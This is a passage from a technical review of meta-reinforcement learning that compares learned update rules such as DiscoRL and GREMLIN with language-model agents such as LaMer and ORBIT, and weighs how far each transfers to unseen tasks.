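After meta-training only on grid worlds, GROOVE beat LPG on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on one. On four Procgen games, chosen because A2C could learn them, it won two, lost one and tied one. Both rules performed worse than the best hand-written algorithms on Atari. Choosing better toy environments therefore improved transfer but did not produce a general-purpose rule that could compete with those algorithms.

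### DiscoRL and its larger training set

DiscoRL learned its rule from complex games instead. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that defines the loss function for an agent's policy and predictions. The rule takes in actions, rewards and the agent's predictions, and returns the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have produced (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). Training then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

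Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the released version, Disco103. Its agents output a policy, 600 numbers with no preset meaning, further predictions for each action, and a conventional estimate of future reward. The rule has one recurrent network that processes stretches of experience and another whose memory $h$ lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. Leaving out some running averages, an update is

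$$(u_t, h_{t+1}) = U_\eta(\tau_t, h_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{Opt}(\theta_t, u_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the recent experience and predictions, $u_t$ is the update that the rule proposes, and Opt is a standard optimiser, which turns proposed updates into weight changes. The rule's parameters $\eta$ stay fixed at test time, but its memory changes, so the same experience can lead to different updates early and late in training.

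Luo tested what this memory does in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. With the memory intact, Disco103 learned well when all rewards were multiplied by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule worked only with factors from 1 to 1,000, so the memory helped it cope with unusually small rewards. The memory made less difference in MinAtar's Breakout, where agents kept their performance at all five reward scales tested, with or without the memory.

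To discover the rule, Oh and colleagues trained a large population of agents in different environments and adjusted the shared rule to raise their returns. Each agent lived for 20 to 200 million steps. They ran the process with two sets of environments:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | Used for discovery | Used for discovery |
| ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Held out | Used for discovery |
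| Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban | Held out | Held out |

Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34.2 billion in total. Disco103 used 2,048 cores of TPUv3, a specialised machine-learning processor, for 60 hours. LPG used 16 cores of an older type for 24 hours, so Disco103 used 320 times as many core-hours.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives Disco57's interquartile mean score on Atari as 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This is higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules, but Disco57 was trained on these games, so the evidence of transfer comes from held-out benchmarks. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL performed well in environments not used in discovery, including some with radically different observations and actions. The rule also worked for agents with many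 more parameters and much more training data than those used in discovery.

Performance improved as Oh and colleagues increased the number, diversity and complexity of the discovery environments and the total experience, so Disco103 is a stronger rule than Disco57. But only results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban can show whether the extra environments improved transfer, because Disco103's training set included ProcGen and DMLab-30. The larger set also differed from the smaller one in several ways, so comparing the two rules can't show which change mattered most. Jackson and colleagues' experiments suggest that both the number and the kind of environments matter.

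### GREMLIN and random environments

DiscoRL depends on games that people designed. Gaspard tested whether random neural networks could replace these games, using a small version of DiscoRL called GREMLIN in a single discovery run.

In each generated game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and an episode lasts 128 steps. A network with random weights proposes a next state $u_t$, and the game moves part of the way there:

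$$s_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)s_t + \alpha u_t.$$

The reward comes from two more random networks:

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \ne \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1}).$$

The reward depends on two functions. The first, $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$, assigns each state a preferred action, and the agent loses half a point whenever it chooses a different one. The second, $f$, scores the next state between −1 and 1. The agent may therefore do best by accepting an immediate penalty to reach a better state.

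Many random games would be of little use for training. Gaspard trained two agents on each candidate game with a variant of DQN, a hand-written algorithm that learns the values of actions. He kept the game only if both agents beat the best constant action and the best repeating pattern of actions. Sixteen of the games that passed became the training set. Meta-training used 224.8 million steps, and Disco57 used about 150 times as many.

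GREMLIN closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on groups of these training games, and an average of 96% on four unseen games from the same generator. Gaspard then tested it on six human-designed tasks, with five new agents per method and 4 million steps each. The table gives average returns and, in the last column, the share of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN that GREMLIN closed, calculated from those returns.

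| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed by GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in every task, although DQN always did better. GREMLIN's hand-written optimiser achieved little with the untrained rule, so the learned rule must account for the difference, and the agents could not have inherited any behaviour from the random games. Without this control, the optimiser might have explained the agents' improvement, as the policy gradient might in MAML.

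The improvement was unreliable on some tasks. In Space Invaders, three GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule's average. The study had only one discovery run, so it can't show how often the method would produce a useful rule.

Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest, although the conditions were unlike those of its discovery. The agents were small, received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images, and trained for a fifth of DiscoRL's shortest lifetime. Its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents, and its agents also varied widely on Qbert. Both games were in its discovery set. DQN did better on Acrobot and LunarLander, the two tasks outside that set.

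### Rules written as programs

A neural update rule is hard to inspect and may overfit its training environments. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared it with several alternatives. One was distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs. Another was converting the network into a formula. The last was to have a language model, o3-mini, start from a hand-written algorithm, write a rule as a program, test it and propose improvements.

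LPO and OPEN learn different parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. LPO replaces the part of PPO, a common hand-written algorithm, that discourages large policy changes. OPEN is an optimiser that also uses information such as how long training has lasted. These rules were trained mostly on one simulated robot or on four MinAtar games, while LPG was trained on grid worlds.

| Learned component | Inputs | Best result on unseen environments |
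|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7 | Language model's program |
| Basic optimiser | 8 | Language model's program |
| OPEN without memory | About 20 | Neural networks, while the programs failed |
| OPEN with memory | About 20 | Language model's program |
| LPG | 19 | Distilled networks, by an uncertain margin |

The language model's version of LPO did worse than the neural rules on the training environments but better on unseen ones. Goldie and colleagues expected this, because the program stayed close to PPO, which people had already developed to work on many tasks. The language model's best replacement for OPEN with memory was also very similar to Adam, a standard optimiser. Much of this transfer therefore came from human algorithm design. The method also needs a good algorithm to start from, and Goldie and colleagues had no practical one for LPG.

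The programs also had the advantage of learning rates tuned separately for each test environment, which requires some training on the test task before the evaluation. Each rule came from a single meta-training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The formulas never clearly improved transfer, which counts against the idea that a rule generalises better simply because it is short and readable.

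In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to move further from known algorithms by prohibiting the language models from using standard components, such as value functions that learn from their own later estimates. One resulting program learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate its plans. They compared it with PPO on five environments not used in the search. It won clearly on Swimmer (248 to 95) and narrowly on Reacher, tied on a pendulum task, and lost slightly on Pusher and badly on Walker2d (1,604 to 3,163). The program's scores are somewhat generous because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment.

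In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve working algorithms, one task at a time. They then tested four of the improved algorithms, each on eight other walking and running tasks. Three beat the original algorithm on six or seven of the eight, but the fourth did so on only two.

The fourth program changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps. A switch at step 300,000 comes 30% of the way through a run of a million steps, but never happens in a run of 200,000. The better programs used the fraction of training completed, or set thresholds from the agent's recent errors. These relative measures adjust when the length of training or the size of the rewards changes.

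### Do these rules give up speed for breadth?

Meta-RL is meant to produce agents that learn quickly, but using a learned rule to train each agent from random weights seems to sacrifice that speed. MIER adapted to new running tasks within 400 steps. GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the goal in Acrobot after 500,000 steps, though four out of five learned to do so by 4 million. Critics could argue that learned rules transfer widely only because they are as slow as the algorithms they were meant to replace.

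Transferring only the learning rule wastes experience when the new task is of a familiar kind. If a robot that can already run has to run at a new speed, its new network must learn to use the legs again, because the rule contains no information about them. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in OmniRL, where broader generalisation came with slower adaptation.

However, the number of steps depends heavily on the task. In a larger version of Catch, Luo's Disco103 agents nearly reached their final score after about 133,000 steps with a high learning rate. With a low learning rate, they needed about 500,000 steps but finished with a score of 0.995 instead of 0.974. Complex games take longer partly because the agent's network must learn to interpret its observations, whichever learning rule is used.

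RL² is not a practical option on tasks with a new format, so the choice there is between a learned rule and a hand-written one, both of which train an agent from random weights. A learned rule can therefore be useful even if it needs millions of steps, as long as it needs fewer than a hand-written rule or reaches a better policy.

Evidence on whether learned rules work better than hand-written ones is mixed. DiscoRL outperformed many hand-written algorithms in its large-scale tests, but DQN usually did better in Gaspard's smaller tests. Luo found that Disco103 beat DQN in a continuous version of Catch (0.939 to 0.769) but lost to it in a tracking task (0.731 to 0.964). When Luo reversed the actions in Catch halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. This advantage disappeared when DQN stored about as much old experience as Disco103, so DQN's larger store of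 outdated data had been holding it back.

Rare rewards also remain hard to find with learned rules. In DeepSea, a test of exploration that gets harder with depth, Disco103, A2C and DQN each solved most runs at a depth of 12, but none did so reliably at greater depths. In another of Luo's experiments, all 30 runs on the full Atari version of Pong stayed near the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network no longer responded to any of 18 test images. Luo treats this as a problem with the set-up that needs diagnosis, so it is weak evidence against the rule itself, but it does show that a rule can be compatible with a task's format and still fail to train an agent on it.

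As with other meta-training, the overall saving depends on the number of tasks. If a rule took 34.2 billion steps to discover and halved the training for each task, it would need to be used on 342 tasks of 200 million steps each to save as many steps as its discovery took. For tasks that need only 4 million steps each, the number would be 17,100. A published rule can be used on that many tasks because many people can use it, whereas a policy trained for one robot has far fewer uses.

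Fast adaptation may also be compatible with broad generalisation if a learned rule trains an agent that already has useful weights, much as gradient updates helped VariBAD recover on unfamiliar tasks. The agent would start with relevant behaviour on familiar tasks, and the rule could revise that behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But LPG and GREMLIN learned their rules from agents that started with random weights, so applying such a rule to an agent with entrenched behaviour from another task would itself be a test of transfer.

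## Sequence models and language-model agents

Learned update rules transfer widely but train agents slowly. Moeini and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that agents with fixed weights can also transfer widely. They accept that early methods such as RL² generalised poorly outside the training distribution, but hold that methods since Algorithm Distillation generalise much better. Chalvidal and colleagues, by contrast, claim that generality remains the hardest property to obtain.

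Moeini and colleagues suggest that the early networks identified the training task most like the test task and acted as if they faced that one, while the newer networks run a more general learning algorithm as they process their history. They list the reason for the improvement as an open problem. Chen and colleagues' tests for posterior sampling showed that it is hard to tell which algorithm a network runs.

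### What was new in Algorithm Distillation's tests

Laskin and colleagues tested Algorithm Distillation, which imitates recorded learning histories, on tasks with new goals and reward assignments but the same observations and actions.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bandit | Which arms usually paid best | Ten arms and 100 pulls |
| Dark Room | The goal cell | Room, moves and coordinates |
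| Dark Key-to-Door | The cells of an invisible key and door | Room, moves and coordinates |
| Watermaze | The position of a hidden platform | A 3D maze, its controls and camera images |

Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible pairs of cells, and training used fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer became nearly optimal on mostly unseen pairs, but Laskin and colleagues describe this as in-distribution generalisation. In Watermaze, the method learned from images and its return was within 13% of RL²'s, though the new platform positions came from the same uniform distribution as the training positions.

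In the Algorithm Distillation experiments, only the bandit task was meant to be out of distribution. The better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well on the new bandits as UCB, the hand-written strategy that had produced its training histories, while RL² did worse. But even-numbered arms were apparently better in about 5% of training cases, so the test bandits do not meet the formal definition of out of distribution, which requires that they be absent from training.

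The choice of UCB probably explains much of the result. UCB treats all arms alike until it has seen their rewards, so training a network to imitate it does little to encourage an initial preference for odd-numbered arms, whereas RL² training does encourage one. An imitator of UCB would also have tried the third arm in the earlier three-armed example. If this explanation is right, the broad generalisation came from a human-designed algorithm, as it did for the update rules that language models wrote by modifying PPO.

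The other evidence in Moeini and colleagues' survey is mixed. They cite AdA, whose 1,000 held-out tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks. A stronger example is a 2023 model from Kirsch and colleagues, which trained on the simulated ant and then solved a pole-balancing task. However, the survey reports that new Procgen video games have proved difficult, especially without expert demonstrations. Two studies made progress in an easier setting, which kept the training games but made limited changes such as new textures. For ML45, the survey cites success only on the 45 training families. The survey supports the claim that newer methods generalise better than RL² did, but not that they can usually learn new kinds of task.

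### What changes when the agent reads and writes text

A language-model agent takes a text description of its situation and generates its next action. The same network can process descriptions of a kitchen and a web shop, so a new task does not need a new encoder. Pretraining on large amounts of text also gives the agent knowledge that meta-training does not provide, so an agent that has never practised cooling food may still look for a fridge.

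A shared format does not guarantee transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were web shopping, question answering with a search engine, crafting, household chores and a grid world. Across two model sizes, scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, while the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. After training in the grid world, the larger model's score on web shopping fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

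Xi and colleagues link these differences to the background knowledge each environment requires and to its observations and actions. Although every environment uses text, the agent may have to write a search query in one and a command to pick up an object in another. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that transfer also depends on how rich the state information is in the training environment and how complex the planning is.

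### LaMer and training across attempts

These agents trained on single episodes, so nothing rewarded them for using one attempt to improve the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, which applies the idea behind RL² to a language model with 4 billion parameters. The agent has up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan, then starts again from the same initial state. Its earlier actions and reflections stay in its context, and its weights do not change during the test.

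In training, an action in attempt $n$ receives credit for later attempts as well as for its own:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt, and $N = 3$. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.6 by default. Success earns 10 points, so if the agent fails once and then succeeds, the actions of the first attempt share in a credit of up to 6. This makes gathering information early worthwhile. Training also rewards each reflection according to the result of the next attempt.

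Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same model and the same number of training episodes per update. The table gives the share of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. For ordinary reinforcement learning, it shows the best of four algorithms.

| Environment | Ordinary RL, one | Ordinary RL, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
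| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, simulated shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

LaMer started lower on two of the three tasks but gained much more from further attempts, as expected of an agent that learns during the test. The ordinary agents in this table could not see their earlier attempts. When given the same memory as LaMer, they solved 47.9%, 60.4% and 74.0% within three attempts, so memory alone accounts for little of the difference. On MineSweeper, LaMer did better when it kept only its reflections (80.5%) than when it kept only its past actions and observations (69.5%).

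Jiang and colleagues tested generalisation to new kinds of task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore and held out two: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and putting away two objects.

| Chore | Role | Prompting only | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Training | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine in light | Training | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
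| Clean and place | Training | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place | Training | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place | Held out | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Pick two and place | Held out | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer led ordinary reinforcement learning by 22.9 and 14.2 percentage points on the held-out chores. Its average was 28.8 points lower on the held-out chores than on the training chores, compared with 36.2 points lower for ordinary reinforcement learning. The untrained model's average was also 27.5 points lower, so LaMer's gap may reflect harder chores rather than a large loss in transfer.

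The ALFWorld table doesn't give separate scores for each attempt, so it doesn't show how much LaMer improved during the test. Jiang and colleagues also don't state how many attempts the agents had in this experiment, or whether the ordinary agent could see its earlier ones. In the other three environments, memory changed the ordinary agent's success by at most 5.3 points, much less than LaMer's lead on ALFWorld.

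The held-out chores are also close to the training ones. Cooling replaces one appliance with another, and putting away two objects repeats a familiar chore. The prompt states the goal in words and lists the permitted actions at every step. As with AdA, the agent never has to infer an unknown reward function.

### Games outside the training set

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change between training and test tasks. Its method, ORBIT, trained a language model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per task and a reward for each success. The model was then tested on navigating an unknown maze and on Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden code from feedback on each guess. The table gives success in the third episode for the 8-billion-parameter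 version.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary RL on the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rose from one episode to the next in both games, whereas the success of the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning soon levelled off or declined. Training on a similar game was not enough to improve play in Mastermind. The ordinary agent had also practised Wordle, which like Mastermind gives clues about a hidden sequence, but it still did worse than the untrained model.

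The maze result is less clear evidence for meta-training. After a failed first episode, ORBIT visited an average of 4.7 new places in the second, compared with 4.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.6 for the untrained model. Most of the increase over the untrained model therefore also appeared with ordinary training. The episodes were short, with nine moves in the maze and three guesses in Mastermind, because the whole history had to fit in the model's context.

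In a separate experiment on model size, larger models succeeded more often in the third episode. Lin and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the best third-episode success for each size, so those scores are probably somewhat too high. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends meta-RL for language models to games against other agents and reports strong generalisation to unseen opponents.

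Transfer was much weaker when the agent had to learn something across separate tasks. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built sequences of ten games that share a hidden regularity. In one example, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793. A good learner starts by repeatedly halving the range, notices that the answers recur, and then tries those two numbers first in later games.

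Three commercial models often failed to use information from earlier games in later ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output stated that nine past answers all lay between 1,461 and 2,278, but its first guess in the tenth game was 5,365, the middle of the full range. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these failures may no longer be typical.

Mittal and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on whole sequences from three games and tested it on a fourth. The table compares its total reward over ten rounds with those of the untrained model and a model trained on all four games. The last column is calculated from these rewards.

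| Held-out game | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 | 12% |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 | 25% |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 | 13% |
| Secretary, accepting or rejecting candidates | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 | 2% |

Rewards rose by 14% on average, about an eighth of the gain from training on the game itself. Some of the rise may reflect better play in each round rather than learning across rounds. In number guessing, the trained model's reward was 9% lower in the last round than in the first. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the other three games would help separate the two effects, but Mittal and colleagues report none for this test.

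### A learned skill that made results worse

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, found a clearer failure. They split the agent into two models, an actor and a reflector. The actor attempts a batch of tasks, and the reflector reads what happened and writes new instructions for the actor to use on other tasks of the same kind. Only the reflector is trained. Because each task appears only once, the reflector has to write advice that applies to the whole kind.

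Training a reflector that read three episodes at a time raised success on the two held-out ALFWorld chores also used to evaluate LaMer. Compared with an untrained reflector, success rose from 42.4% to 49.2% on cooling and from 34.6% to 42.5% on putting away two objects. Its advice for the cooling chore included considering the fridge, although no training task had involved cooling.

Shalev and colleagues then took reflectors trained on MiniHack, a set of grid-world tasks, and used them in ALFWorld. The trained reflector that read three episodes at a time did worse than the untrained one on all six chores, with an average success rate of 43.9% compared with 52.3%. The one that read five did better than its untrained counterpart on four of the six, and averaged 54.0% compared with 48.2%. But the untrained reflector worked better with three episodes than with five, so the best trained reflector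 beat the best untrained one by only 1.7 percentage points.

Shalev and colleagues attribute the failure to training on small batches, where every attempt may fail and leave the reflector nothing to learn from. The negative result is therefore evidence about this training set-up more than about meta-training in general. All these figures count only the best of ten sets of instructions from each run, chosen on the same tasks used for scoring. This affects both reflectors, but it exaggerates their improvement over the initial instructions.

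### Has pretraining already covered the test tasks?

In these studies, "unseen" means absent from meta-training. The underlying models had previously been trained on huge collections of text, which probably include the rules of Mastermind and may include descriptions of ALFWorld or worked solutions to it. Critics could argue that the agents are recalling these tasks, and that their success shows nothing about tasks the models have never encountered.

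Some evidence supports this objection. The untrained model in LaMer's experiment already succeeded on 42.8% of the cooling tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, attributes strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to the large share of pretraining text on those subjects.

But prior exposure alone can't explain why LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning, since both started from the same pretrained model. The same applies to ORBIT. Meta-training must have added something, and it may have trained the model either to learn from failure or to make better use of what it had learned about kitchens and codes in pretraining. In the second case, the advantage would disappear on a task that no text describes.

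An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the agent rules that pretraining cannot contain:

1. Researchers generate a household world at random after the model's pretraining has ended, and keep it private. Objects and appliances have invented names, and only experience reveals that, say, a "dax" cools whatever is left inside it. A twin world has the same layout, actions and rules, but ordinary names.
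2. They take three copies of one model. One receives meta-training on ordinary chores, one receives ordinary reinforcement learning on the same chores, and one receives no further training. All three can see their earlier attempts.
3. They test every copy in both worlds and report success after each attempt. Objects move between attempts, so the agent has to remember what a dax does and not just where it put something.
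4. They train another copy directly on the invented world, to find out how much success is possible there.

The measure of learning is the gain in success rate $S$ from the first attempt to the last, $\Delta = S_{\text{last}} - S_{\text{first}}$. Suppose that in the invented world the meta-trained copy rises from 10% to 45% and the ordinary copy from 10% to 15%. Pretraining could not have supplied that world's rules, so the meta-trained copy must have learned them better. If it gained more only in the world with ordinary names, meta-training would have improved its use of existing knowledge.

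*LatentGym* comes closest to this design, because the experimenter chooses the hidden regularity and can draw it at random. The model could not have learned from any text that the answers would be 137 and 793. However, the games are well known, so pretraining had probably covered their rules, and transfer in that study was still weak.

A further step would be to change the rules partway through, so that the dax starts to heat things. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) argues that success on held-out tasks doesn't show whether an agent can recover from such a change or discard outdated evidence. An agent that relies on its written history might keep trusting an old reflection that is no longer true.

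Even in an invented world, a language model would bring general skills from pretraining, such as ruling out possibilities one by one. The untrained copy shows how far those skills go without meta-training. They may go quite far, since Shalev and colleagues' untrained reflector raised success on the cooling chore from 13.3% to 42.4%, although only the second figure is a maximum.
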